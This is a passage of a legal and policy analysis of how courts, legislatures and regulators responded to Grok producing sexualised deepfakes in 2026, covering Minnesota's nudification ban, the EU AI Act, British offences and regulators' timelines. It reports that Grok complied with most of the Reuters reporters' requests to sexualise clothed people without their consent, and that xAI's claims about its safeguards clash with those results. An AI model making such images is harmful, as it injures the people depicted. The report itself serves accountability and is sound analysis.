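
Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so it would not protect xAI from a federal prosecution over CSAM. In civil cases and cases under state law, a company can use Section 230 against claims that treat the company as the publisher of somebody else's content. How well that defence works for xAI depends on the claims brought over Grok.

Claims that a company broke its promises are the safest, because the promises are the company's own words. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California let such claims continue against Yolo, an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban users who bullied others. The court dismissed claims that the app's anonymous design was dangerous. The ruling does not bind state courts in Virginia or Oregon, but it suggests why the attorneys general relied so heavily on deception claims, which could succeed without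 a court deciding who made Grok's pictures.

That question is harder to avoid in a claim about the design of Grok or the images themselves. xAI can liken Grok to the open comment box in the *Roommates.com* case, but the comparison is weak because a comment box only displays what somebody typed. The *Yolo* ruling on design is also distinguishable, because users wrote the harmful messages in that case. During the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content that an AI system generates, but the court did not rule on the point.

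The private suits address the question more directly. In January Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York, alleging that Grok had made explicit deepfakes of her. Her complaint, quoted by Delouya and Gold in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, describes a product that "uses AI to undress, humiliate, and sexually exploit victims". Because the complaint describes the harm as something Grok does, she can argue that she is suing over xAI's own conduct, not other people's posts.

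The class action that three Tennessee teenagers filed in March may be the harder test. They allege that somebody used xAI's technology to turn pictures of them into abuse material, apparently through third-party apps powered by Grok, according to SFist. If so, xAI did not host the result and may never have dealt with the person who requested it. The company could argue that the app's operator and its customer were responsible for the content, and the teenagers could reply that xAI's model still produced the unlawful part. They would also have to show that xAI could have foreseen and prevented this use of its model, which is less of a problem for St. Clair because her complaint is about Grok itself. No ruling in either case appears to have settled the Section 230 question.

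xAI has also used its contracts with users. It sued St. Clair in a federal court in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. That suit concerned where she could sue, so it does not test whether a developer is liable for the images, but it could make litigation slower and more expensive for a victim who has an account. Anna could not have agreed to those terms if she had never used the service. Against people who make illegal images, SpaceXSI's November statement mentions action on their accounts and reports to law enforcement, but no lawsuits.

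## Laws that ban the tool itself: Minnesota, the European Union and Britain in 2026

In 2026 lawmakers in Minnesota, the EU and Britain banned the supply of nudification tools. Such a ban lets an authority act before anyone has shared an image or a victim has found one. The state suits over Grok, by contrast, depend largely on what xAI told its customers, and removal rules apply only after somebody has posted a picture.

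Deciding which tools to ban is hard because nearly any modern image editor can alter a photograph of a person, and most people use these programs for harmless things. A legislature can define a banned tool by its purpose, its output, or how well its developer guards against misuse. Britain mainly chose purpose, Minnesota chose output, and the EU combined purpose with safeguards.

### Minnesota's House File 1606

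In February 2026 three women told a committee of the Minnesota House that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual fakes of them. One said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account, and had done the same to more than 80 other women. She still does not know where the pictures are, so a right to have a particular image removed would do little for her. The state's lawyers retell this testimony in their main defence of the law that followed, the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

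The bill, House File 1606, passed the two chambers by a combined 197 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 7 May. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group that often fights restrictions on speech, supported it (*HF 1606*, 2026).

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or video with it, or from doing so on a user's behalf. It also bans advertising such a service. To nudify means to alter or generate an image or video so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The law covers only results realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that person.

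The law exempts services that require technical skill from the user, which it defines as a substantial application of individual skill and judgment by a human creator. The exemption would probably cover software for retouching photographs by hand, but it would not cover a chatbot that makes images from typed requests.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A court could set a much lower sum, though news reports often describe the penalty as a flat fine. A developer whose tool produced 20 such pictures could face up to $10 million. Anyone shown in a picture can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, for punitive damages and for an injunction. The penalty money goes to services for crime victims, through a fund that legislators later adjusted (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Nudification technology*).

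The law took effect on 1 August. It omits three things found in many laws on intimate images. Its definition does not mention consent, so it covers a woman who uses an app to make a nude picture of herself. A company can violate the law regardless of what it knew or intended, and having taken reasonable precautions is no defence. These omissions make the law much easier to enforce, and they are the main targets of xAI's lawsuit.

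### The course of *X.AI v. Ellison*

xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Two days later it asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a judge can hold a proper hearing, and for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the end of the case.

Judge Donovan Frank refused the emergency order on 31 July. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm to the company was not immediate. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* calls the wait "kind of silly" but does not treat it as an answer to the constitutional objections.

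The US Justice Department then filed a statement in the case on 18 August. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but took no side on the injunction, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The article's headline therefore slightly overstates the department's support for xAI.

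On 4 September Frank also refused the preliminary injunction. An American court weighs four things before granting one: whether the claimant will probably win, whether it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and the public interest. Frank based his decision on the last three. He wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had truly feared irreparable harm, and that the balance "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

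Frank did not decide whether the law was constitutional. He called the issues complex and left them for later in the case, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) described the ruling in the same way. The state had also asked Frank to dismiss the suit, but both sides agreed to postpone that question, and he paused the request on 1 September, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

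xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid penalties, and eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reported that it altered Grok there before the September ruling. Frank took those changes into account. They helped the state, because a company that can switch off one feature in one state has trouble showing that the law threatens its business. But they also gave xAI an argument, because users in Minnesota had lost a feature with many lawful uses.

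xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six neighbouring states, granted the injunction that Frank had refused. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) described the order as putting the law on hold while the company pursues its case. It was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Carmenaty (2026), in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*. Ellison's office said it strongly disagreed and would go on defending the law. No later ruling appears to have become public by early December.

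The order is somewhat surprising because the state's lawyers had cited two Eighth Circuit decisions from 2026 that require a claimant to prove irreparable harm separately, even in a free speech case. One of them, *Kohls v. Ellison*, concerned another Minnesota law on deepfakes. The judges who granted xAI's request may have thought that the threat of $500,000 penalties met that standard, or they may have had strong doubts about the law itself. They gave no reasons, so the order is weak evidence of how the appeal will end.

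It is also unclear how many companies the order protects. xAI asked the district court to bar enforcement of the law against xAI. If the appeals court granted no more than that, Ellison could still use the law against an ordinary nudify service, the kind of business legislators had mostly heard about.

### The free speech argument

The First Amendment protects pictures as well as words. When a law restricts speech because of what it expresses, American courts call it "content-based" and apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that it has a compelling interest and chose the least restrictive way to serve it. Few laws survive that test. A law that burdens speech for some other reason faces intermediate scrutiny, under which it must serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Much of the argument in *X.AI v. Ellison* therefore concerns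 which test applies.

xAI calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban". It says that the law depends on the content of the picture, because a service breaks it only if the picture shows a particular part of the body. Overbreadth is a separate doctrine, under which a company can attack a law because of its effect on other people's lawful speech. The company must show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones.

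xAI's examples are meant to show that there are many. The law borrows its definition of an intimate part from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, so xAI argues that it reaches pictures with no nudity in them. It has no exception for politics, art, medicine or journalism, and xAI suggests that it could forbid a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman. It applies to consenting adults. And because it punishes a company that forbids nudification and enforces its rules, xAI expects developers to block lawful edits out of caution.

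xAI cites the state's existing deepfake law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which both target distribution, as less restrictive alternatives. It has also begun suing users who it says evaded Grok's protections.

Masnick (2026), the editor of Techdirt, has little sympathy for Musk but reached much the same conclusion in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*. The article compares House File 1606 with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld under strict scrutiny in *Minnesota v. Casillas* (2020). The court stressed that the earlier law covered only intentional sharing without consent, defined the images carefully and had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, education and matters of public interest. House File 1606 has no consent or intent requirement, and its only exemption is the one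 for technical skill.

The comparison is xAI's best argument, because legislators had something close to a model in *Casillas* and did not follow it. Masnick also notes that the law covers more than images of children, and thinks a narrow ban on AI-generated CSAM might have survived.

Minnesota's lawyers reply that the law regulates a tool and that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. They describe Grok Imagine as a product with a feature that xAI admits it can switch off, and they say the expression belongs to the users. They also argue that xAI cannot speak for users who want to nudify people, because it claims to ban those users. The lawyers compare the law to a federal ban on devices for breaking copyright locks, which courts have treated as a rule about conduct.

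This seems right for a site that only undresses people in photos, but less convincing for a general image editor, because nobody can tell whether the editor has broken the law without looking at what its pictures show. Even if the court agrees that Grok is a tool, it may still find that the law restricts what people can express with it.

The state has better answers to some of xAI's examples. On parody, it says the law covers only pictures that would lead a reasonable person to believe the body part was real, which excludes cartoons and probably crude montages. But the law might still cover a photorealistic picture of a politician as a strongman, since a viewer could know the scene was a joke and still believe the chest was the politician's own. The state's lawyers seem to recognize this problem, because they add that people can make such pictures with conventional editing software. On consent,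 they say that an adult who wants a nude picture can take one.

Their most persuasive point is that xAI's alternatives all apply after somebody has shared an image. For those laws to work, somebody has to see the picture, recognise the victim and find either a platform that will remove it or a culprit whom the state can reach. The legislature heard that more than half of victims do not know who made the pictures. The state argues that the injury to a person's dignity occurs when the tool makes the image, because at least one other person sees it then.

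xAI's own figures also help the state. In its complaint the company reported suspending 50,000 accounts and making 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026, and the state's lawyers ask how existing laws can be enough if the volume is still so large. They note that xAI offered no comparable figures for the lawful pictures that the ban would prevent, although a company attacking a whole law has to supply that kind of evidence. xAI could answer that the reports show its enforcement is working.

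The state's lawyers overreach in one place, where they cite *Casillas* to argue that nonconsensual sexual images have no constitutional protection. In the passages Masnick quotes, the court held that the state had not justified a new category of unprotected speech, and it upheld the law in that case only because it was narrow.

The law professor Jeff Kosseff was more cautious in MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). A court had blocked much of a California law on deceptive election images, but he thought Minnesota probably had the stronger case because intimate fakes are much further from political speech. That distinction is fair, but a court could still strike down the Minnesota law for being too broad. A consent exception and a defence for reasonable safeguards would remove much of the problem, though they would make each case slower to prove.

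### What American courts have held on artificial images of children

The state's lawyers also argue that the law is plainly valid when Grok generates pornographic images of children, because *New York v. Ferber* leaves such images unprotected. No court has decided this point in the case, and the argument omits an important distinction.

The pictures in *Ferber* were made by abusing real children, which is partly why the Supreme Court reached the opposite result on wholly artificial images in *Ashcroft*. The Court did not rule in *Ashcroft* on altered photographs of real children, but it said they were closer to the material in *Ferber*.

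The Eighth Circuit, which is now hearing xAI's appeal, ruled in *United States v. Anderson* (2014) on the conviction of a man who had altered a photograph of a real child to make a sexual image. The court did not treat the image as automatically unprotected speech, because no sexual abuse was involved in making it. It applied strict scrutiny and upheld the conviction because of the harm to the child in the picture. The decision supports Minnesota's view that a fake can injure a real person badly enough to justify a ban. It also suggests that the state may have to satisfy strict scrutiny even where its case is strongest.

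House File 1606 mostly does not cover images of wholly invented children, because it requires an identifiable individual. Prosecutors can still charge people over obscene images of such children under the 2003 law they used against Steven Anderegg. The judge in that case dismissed the possession charge because of *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 ruling that people may keep obscene material in their own homes, and the government appealed. *Stanley* protects private possession, but it has never given companies, including AI developers, a right to supply obscene material to the public.

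### The European Union's prohibition

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, already banned a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states added generated image abuse to that list as part of a package that otherwise mostly simplified and delayed the Act's requirements. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

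It bans companies from putting on the EU market an AI system intended to make CSAM, or to make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. That part plainly covers a nudify service such as Clothoff.

The prohibition also covers a system whose supplier has not taken reasonable measures to prevent such images. The Parliament's negotiating position in March instead exempted systems with effective safety measures. Under either wording, a general-purpose tool with weak safeguards can fall under the ban even if its developer never meant it for abuse. This is the biggest difference from a ban based only on purpose, and it would have been a serious problem for xAI in January 2026.

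Disputes will mainly be about how much protection counts as reasonable. An authority could compare a developer's filters with those of its competitors, as Oregon does in its complaint, or test the product, as Offlimits did in Amsterdam. A developer would answer that no filter is perfect. The prohibition is only days old, so no authority or court has had time to decide what is reasonable.

Businesses that use an AI system to make the images also break the rule, but the AI Act does not count a private person as a "deployer" if the use is purely personal. Anna's colleague would therefore fall under his country's criminal law, as before.

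National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, are mainly responsible for enforcement. They can order a company to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. The Commission's AI Office can supervise a system when the same company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as xAI did with Grok. That could spare 27 countries from each investigating xAI. It would also let the Commission examine the standalone Grok app, which the Digital Services Act does not.

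The AI Act's maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than the Digital Services Act or the GDPR allows. For small companies the maximum is whichever figure is lower, so the fine would do little to deter a nudify service that declares little income. Withdrawing the service from the market would matter more, if an authority could find the operator. The AI Act applies to suppliers outside the EU. The GDPR does too, but Italy had announced no fine against Clothoff under it by July 2026.

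### Britain's offences

Britain first targeted the people who use these tools. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, unless the person reasonably believed that the adult had consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added both offences to the law on sexual offences. Anna's colleague therefore commits a crime when he sends the request, even if the chatbot refuses.

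A defendant might say that the software made the picture and he only typed some words, but the request offence also lets prosecutors charge him for making the request. The offence works less well against a developer, whose intent is hard to prove, as French prosecutors may also find.

In December 2025 ministers announced that they would make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools. They chose to do this through the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in April 2026. The Act also makes it a crime to possess or supply AI tools made or adapted to produce CSAM. Offences in British criminal justice statutes often take effect on a date that ministers choose later, so supplying a tool may not have become a crime in April.

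Defining the tool by its purpose suits a criminal offence, because prosecutors must prove fault beyond reasonable doubt, and advertising a site for undressing people is nearly enough to prove it. But developers can try to evade the definition by claiming another purpose. Developers presented most of the 13 apps in David Chiu's letters to Apple and Google as face-swapping programs, and would say that this was what the apps were for. A prosecutor would have to look beyond that description to how the developer designed and marketed the product, and what customers mostly did with it.

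An offence of this kind probably would not cover general-purpose chatbots. In Britain, weak safeguards instead fall under the online safety regime, so the government's consultation on AI chatbots matters a great deal for a company like xAI.

### An image editor that sometimes fails

Suppose a company offers a popular photo editor. It blocks sexual edits of real people, tests its filters before each release and fixes the faults that users report. The filters still fail once in every hundred thousand requests, and one of the requests that gets through comes from Anna's colleague.

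| | Minnesota | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the law identifies a forbidden tool | By the picture it produces | By its purpose or its lack of reasonable safeguards | By its purpose |
| Whether this developer breaks the ban | Yes, on the wording | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| Whether the colleague breaks the tool ban or creation offence | No | No, if his use is purely personal | Yes |

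In Minnesota, the developer has allowed a user to nudify an image, and how careful it was doesn't affect whether it broke the law. The court could consider that care when setting the penalty, and Ellison might decide not to bring the case. The developer could invoke Section 230, which House File 1606 expressly leaves intact, but it would have to argue that the colleague supplied the picture that its own system made. Anna would have a claim against a company that can pay, which neither European ban would give her.

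At ten million requests a day, the same failure rate produces a hundred such pictures daily, with a theoretical maximum penalty of $50 million. A developer facing that risk would probably switch off edits of real people in Minnesota, as xAI partly did, or refuse far more edits than the law requires. xAI's complaint about lawful speech is strongest here. The state's lawyers would answer that a hundred victims a day is not a small number, and that only the company can prevent the harm.

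The EU's rule handles this editor more sensibly, because it gives the developer a reason to improve its filters without punishing it for the few failures that good filters still miss. The drawback is a long argument about evidence. An authority has to find out how the safeguards worked, what the developer knew about their weaknesses and what others in the industry were doing. It would probably need internal documents like those Ofcom has been demanding from X for most of a year.

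In Britain, Anna's colleague has committed a crime and the developer has not, which matches most people's sense of who did wrong. It would match much less well if the company knew that its editor failed once in every ten requests, because under a purpose test the developer would still not be guilty.

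## How long each legal tool took and what it changed

The bans on nudification tools in Minnesota and the EU took effect months after Grok's surge of sexualised images, so authorities had to respond with older laws. Some authorities acted within a week, while others had not reached a first finding by early December 2026.

The table counts days from 29 December 2025, when X added its photo-editing feature. Letters and demands for information or documents count as contact. A formal step is a legal notice, a declared investigation or a court claim. A binding order is one that blocks Grok or requires changes to it. A dash means no such step was public by early December.

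| Authority or claimant | First known contact | First formal step | First binding order | First finding of breach | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, IT ministry | 4 | 4 | – | – | – |
| France, Paris prosecutors | 36 | About 4 | – | – | – |
| Malaysia, communications commission | 5 | 5 | 13 | – | – |
| Indonesia, communication ministry | – | 12 | 12 | – | – |
| Britain, Ofcom | 7 | 14 | – | – | – |
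| California, attorney general | 18 | 16 | – | – | – |
| Canada, privacy commissioner | – | 17 | – | 164 | – |
| Philippines, communications department | – | 18 | 18 | – | – |
| Brazil, three agencies | 22 | 22 | 44 | – | – |
| European Commission | 10 | 28 | – | – | – |
| Britain, ICO | – | 36 | – | – | – |
| Ireland, DPC | – | 50 | – | – | – |
| Netherlands, Offlimits | 37 | 52 | 87 | – | – |
| Baltimore | – | 85 | – | – | – |
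| Virginia and Oregon | 25 | 329 | – | – | – |

India's notice of 2 January required X to remove unlawful images, but it counts only as a formal step because its main threat was the loss of legal immunity. The Commission's order of 8 January counts as contact because it only required X to keep documents. In France the first contact was the police search of X's Paris office on 3 February.

Nobody had yet fined X or xAI over the images. Only Canada's privacy commissioner had found a breach, and he cannot order changes or impose fines.

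### Days, weeks and months

Notices and blocks took days. India wrote to X on day 4 and Indonesia blocked Grok on day 12, and neither country first had to prove that the company had broken the law.

Orders to change Grok took weeks. Brazil's agencies issued one on 11 February (day 44), and the Amsterdam judge issued another on 26 March (day 87). The Dutch court accounted for only 35 of those 87 days, since Offlimits did not apply until 19 February. If somebody had applied on 2 January and the court had moved at the same pace, the order would have come on 6 February, still four weeks after the worst of the surge.

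Regulators took months to reach findings, if they reached any. Canada's findings came on 11 June, day 164. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and had still not reached a provisional decision on 14 October, 275 days later, when it announced that it was narrowing the case, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

### What Grok still did after January

The public Grok account changed most. AI Forensics measured a steep fall in sexualised images on X by mid-January, and Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* also reported that the account was no longer producing them in the same numbers. Reuters then tested the chatbot itself.

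Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They said that the subjects had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14 to 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. In 31 of the 45 cases from the first round, the reporters had also said that the person was particularly vulnerable.

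Reuters could not tell whether the second figure was lower because Grok had changed or because of chance. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement.

One test closely resembled what Anna's colleague did in the earlier example. A reporter in London uploaded a male colleague's photograph and told Grok that the man wouldn't like the result and that it was for sharing around the office. Grok made the image.

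The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all. Their refusals make it hard for xAI to argue that the requests were too difficult to catch, and support Oregon's claim that Grok fell below the industry's standard. xAI repeatedly replied to the reporters with "Legacy Media Lies", and neither company answered their detailed questions.

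The test was limited because the reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, so it does not show whether Grok would have made the worst images. X had also promised to block such images only where they were illegal, and Britain's offence of creating them did not take effect until 6 February. But xAI later told Canada's privacy commissioner that on 14 January it had extended its measures against sexual deepfakes of identifiable people to all of Grok. Unless xAI defines a sexual deepfake very narrowly, that is hard to reconcile with the reporters' 29 successes in 43 attempts two weeks later.

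Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that a think tank had analysed content users made with Grok in mid-January and found that an overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence of abuse than Offlimits' single test video of 9 March, which showed a real person. xAI permitted adult content, and some of the people in the analysed content may have been invented.

In June, journalists at WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on Grok's website. According to Social Media Today, dozens led to sexualised material, including some made without the subject's consent, and people had recently shared some of the links on X. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) describes material showing full nudity, sex acts, and celebrities and at least one politician held against their will. xAI removed the links the journalists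 had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

The links were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common such images were. Some of the images may also have been months old, so the findings are stronger evidence that xAI failed to remove abusive material than that its filters were still failing in June. Failing to remove it is still serious, because the material was on xAI's own website, which the company could have searched without waiting for a complaint. xAI also had an unusually good reason to look, since its parent company, SpaceX, was about to sell shares to the public that week.

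In October, The News International repeated the Reuters result without its dates, which made the result sound recent. No independent test of the safeguards SpaceXSI described in November appears to be public.

### What made the company move

*Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, by the law firm CMS, attributes X's January changes to "mounting pressure" from Ofcom, California and other authorities. That seems right, but the phrase lumps together legal power, political pressure and the fear of losing a market.

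Legal power explains little of what happened in the first fortnight. When X announced its restrictions on 14 January, only Indonesia and Malaysia had issued binding orders, and any British or EU fine was probably more than a year away. Politicians responded much faster. Two weeks before the European Commission opened its case, Jochecová (2026), in *EU Commission President criticises X over spread of sexualised AI deepfakes*, reported that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said she was "appalled".

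Fear of losing markets probably mattered more than the size of Indonesia or Malaysia suggests, because two blocks in two days made further blocks seem more likely. India could have withdrawn X's immunity, and Ofcom could have asked a court for a block. X faced all these threats at once, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

Later events make it easier to tell what led companies to act. In Minnesota, xAI suspended features for local users before any court had ruled on whether the nudification ban was constitutional. The ban carried penalties of up to $500,000 for each use from a fixed date. In Canada, a full finding of breach carried no penalty, and the companies refused to suspend the image tool, although they promised audits. When Ofcom pointed out the flaw in X's age checks, X fixed it at once, but the fix probably cost little.

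This suggests that a company moves quickly when it faces a specific sanction soon, or when complying is easy. The size of the maximum fine seems to matter less, since the Commission's case alone doesn't explain any publicly known change to Grok.

Political pressure can also work against a regulator. Vergnolle writes that European authorities face intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act, but there is no public evidence that the pressure has delayed the Grok case.

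### Fair process and the first fortnight

Ofcom said in February that a fair process was essential to making its final decisions robust and ensuring "that they stick". X's legal challenges support this argument. The company has asked the EU's General Court to annul its €120 million fine, which followed a two-year investigation. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "a solid case" and was ready to defend it (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). X has also gone to court before a regulator reached a decision, asking Ireland's High Court in June to halt a separate inquiry by the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, into its complaints procedures (The Irish Times, *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X*, 2026). If an authority skipped a step in the Grok case, X's lawyers would have an easy argument, and a loss on appeal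 would encourage other developers to ignore the same rules.

Regulators can be criticised as too slow because the surge that Conger and colleagues measured was mostly over by the time Indonesia issued the first binding order. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, said in Greens/EFA's *DSA* (2026) that the Commission's investigation came too late and that the damage was "irreparable".

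On 16 January, Ireland's Labour Party (2026) wrote to the Commission that the threshold for decisive action had already been met. Part of its argument was out of date. The party objected that X had merely limited image creation to paying subscribers, but X had restricted those subscribers too two days earlier.

A late finding is more useful against a steady harm than a sudden one. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk from scam advertisements that remained largely unchanged over four annual reports, so a decision could still prevent a great deal of fraud. A decision on Grok cannot undo the harm from the January pictures, but it can make the next developer more careful before a launch if it survives an appeal.

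But fair process explains only part of the delay, because X's chance to reply comes after the provisional decision, which Ofcom has not yet made. Ofcom spent the 275 days gathering and analysing evidence. More staff, faster replies from X or a narrower case from the start could have shortened that work. Ofcom said in October that narrowing the case would help it finish in a timely way.

### Why interim measures went unused

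*Recital 142* of the Digital Services Act says temporary orders should prevent developments that would be very difficult to reverse with a final decision. Under Article 70, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the Commission can order them during proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to "the recipients of the service" and a prima facie finding of a breach. Prima facie means that the evidence points to a breach on a first examination.

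The Commission could not use the power until it opened proceedings on 26 January, day 28, by which time X had already restricted the Grok account. An official said that day that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but doubts about a company's safeguards do not by themselves show urgent damage.

The best later evidence was also of limited use to the Commission, because its case covers only Grok's functions within X. Reuters reporters tested the chatbot, not the public account, and WIRED journalists looked at Grok's website. The wording of Article 70 is another difficulty, because X could argue that a woman without an account is not a recipient of its service, even if a picture on X harms her badly.

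The Commission did impose interim measures on another company, Meta, under competition law. Ribera announced on 9 June 2026 that Meta must restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The order can last up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The law firm Steptoe says the Commission has rarely used its power to impose such measures because the burden of proof is fairly high.

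The Commission gave urgent protection to rival chatbots but not to the women in Grok's pictures. In Meta's case, the restriction was still in place and the Commission could simply tell the company to go back to its old terms. Even this urgent order came about five months after Meta made the change in January.

A threat would probably have worked faster than an order. In 2024 TikTok suspended its Lite rewards programme two days after the Commission said it intended to impose interim measures. If the Commission had opened a case against X on 8 January with a similar threat, X might have stopped Grok's public account from undressing people a few days before 14 January. That would have spared some victims, but most of the surge was over by then. Stopping the abuse that continued on Grok's app and website would have helped more, but the Commission had no power over them under the Act.

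Ofcom could have asked a British court for an interim order against payment firms. Such an order would have suited the days after 8 January, when X was charging for the public account's image feature. But X restricted the account two days after the investigation opened, so there was less of a continuing breach to stop. A court might also have thought it disproportionate to cut off all payments to X because of one feature.

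Authorities could have acted earlier only if they had known about the feature before its launch. British law requires companies to assess the risk of illegal content, but they don't have to send the assessment to the regulator, Ofcom, unless it formally asks, as Ofcom explained in reply to a freedom of information request. The EU's rule is stronger because platforms must send the Commission their assessment of a critical new feature before releasing it.

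## How far countries acted together

Jahangir (2026), in *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*, counted at least eight countries whose authorities had confirmed action against X or xAI by 26 January. Authorities coordinate when they share evidence, divide the work or make a joint demand. If they pursue the same company without doing any of this, they are acting in parallel. India, Malaysia, Britain and Indonesia all contacted X or restricted Grok in the first ten days of January, but nothing public suggests that they planned this together.

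### The privacy authorities' joint statement

The broadest joint step came on 23 February 2026, when the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of privacy regulators, issued its *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, put the number of signatories at 61.

The signatories included the British, Irish, Canadian and Brazilian regulators, all of which had their own Grok cases. No authority from the United States, India, Indonesia, Malaysia or Japan signed.

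The signatories asked companies that develop or use image generators to do four things:

- build strong safeguards against intimate images made without consent, especially of children
- be open about what their systems can do and what happens to people who misuse them
- give people an effective way to have harmful images removed, and respond quickly
- add further protection for children, with information they and their parents can understand

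None of this was binding. The regulators reminded companies of laws that already applied, set no deadline and did not name X, xAI or Grok. They said they aimed to share information about their "approaches" as far as the law allowed, which is a much weaker commitment than sharing evidence.

The statement set a common standard, and after February a developer could hardly claim that only one or two countries expected safeguards from the outset. But the signatories do not appear to have announced a joint investigation of Grok.

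Privacy regulators can investigate jointly. Britain's ICO and Canada's privacy commissioner did so after a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe, and announced their findings together in June 2025. But they later opened separate cases against X and xAI.

### The online safety regulators' network

The Global Online Safety Regulators Network is an informal forum whose members include Ofcom and Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán was chairing it when the scandal broke. The network had already warned in *Regulatory coherence and coordination* (2024) that national laws might pull global companies in different directions.

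On 22 January 2026, eight days after X restricted the Grok account, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network published joint expectations about age checks (Ofcom, 2026). Its members had probably chosen the subject before the scandal, and age checks would not have helped the adults in Grok's pictures. In July, in the network's *Supervision of platforms* (2026), they promised to use shared information and lessons in their supervision. The network has published no joint demand to X about Grok.

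Some cooperation may have happened in private. An Ofcom spokesperson told Jahangir that cooperation continued, within the limits of national laws and restrictions on sharing information. eSafety said it was working closely with regulators that had seen similar patterns. Neither gave details, so outsiders can't tell whether regulators exchanged evidence or only views.

Bennett, who used to run Ofcom's international work on online safety, argues in *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators* (2026) that a single regulator is no match for a company like xAI. Bennett proposes a model based on the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from dozens of countries agree on common expectations without making law or issuing fines. Online safety regulators could agree on when a company must assess a risk and how they will judge the assessment, even if their countries disagree about which content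 is illegal.

Risk assessments are a sensible target for coordination, because Ofcom, the European Commission and Canada's privacy commissioner have all been examining X's. But the Basel Committee on banking supervision includes American supervisors, while the US government opposes much of what British and European online safety regulators do. A similar committee of online safety regulators would have much less influence over the largest platforms without the US, where most of them are based.

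### Dividing the work in Britain and the EU

In Britain, Ofcom and the ICO divided the work. Ofcom announced on 3 February that it had been in close contact with the ICO, which opened its own case that day. The ICO's case covered xAI and the development of Grok as well as X, so together the two regulators could examine how the pictures were made as well as how they spread. By early December, neither regulator had made a finding against X or xAI.

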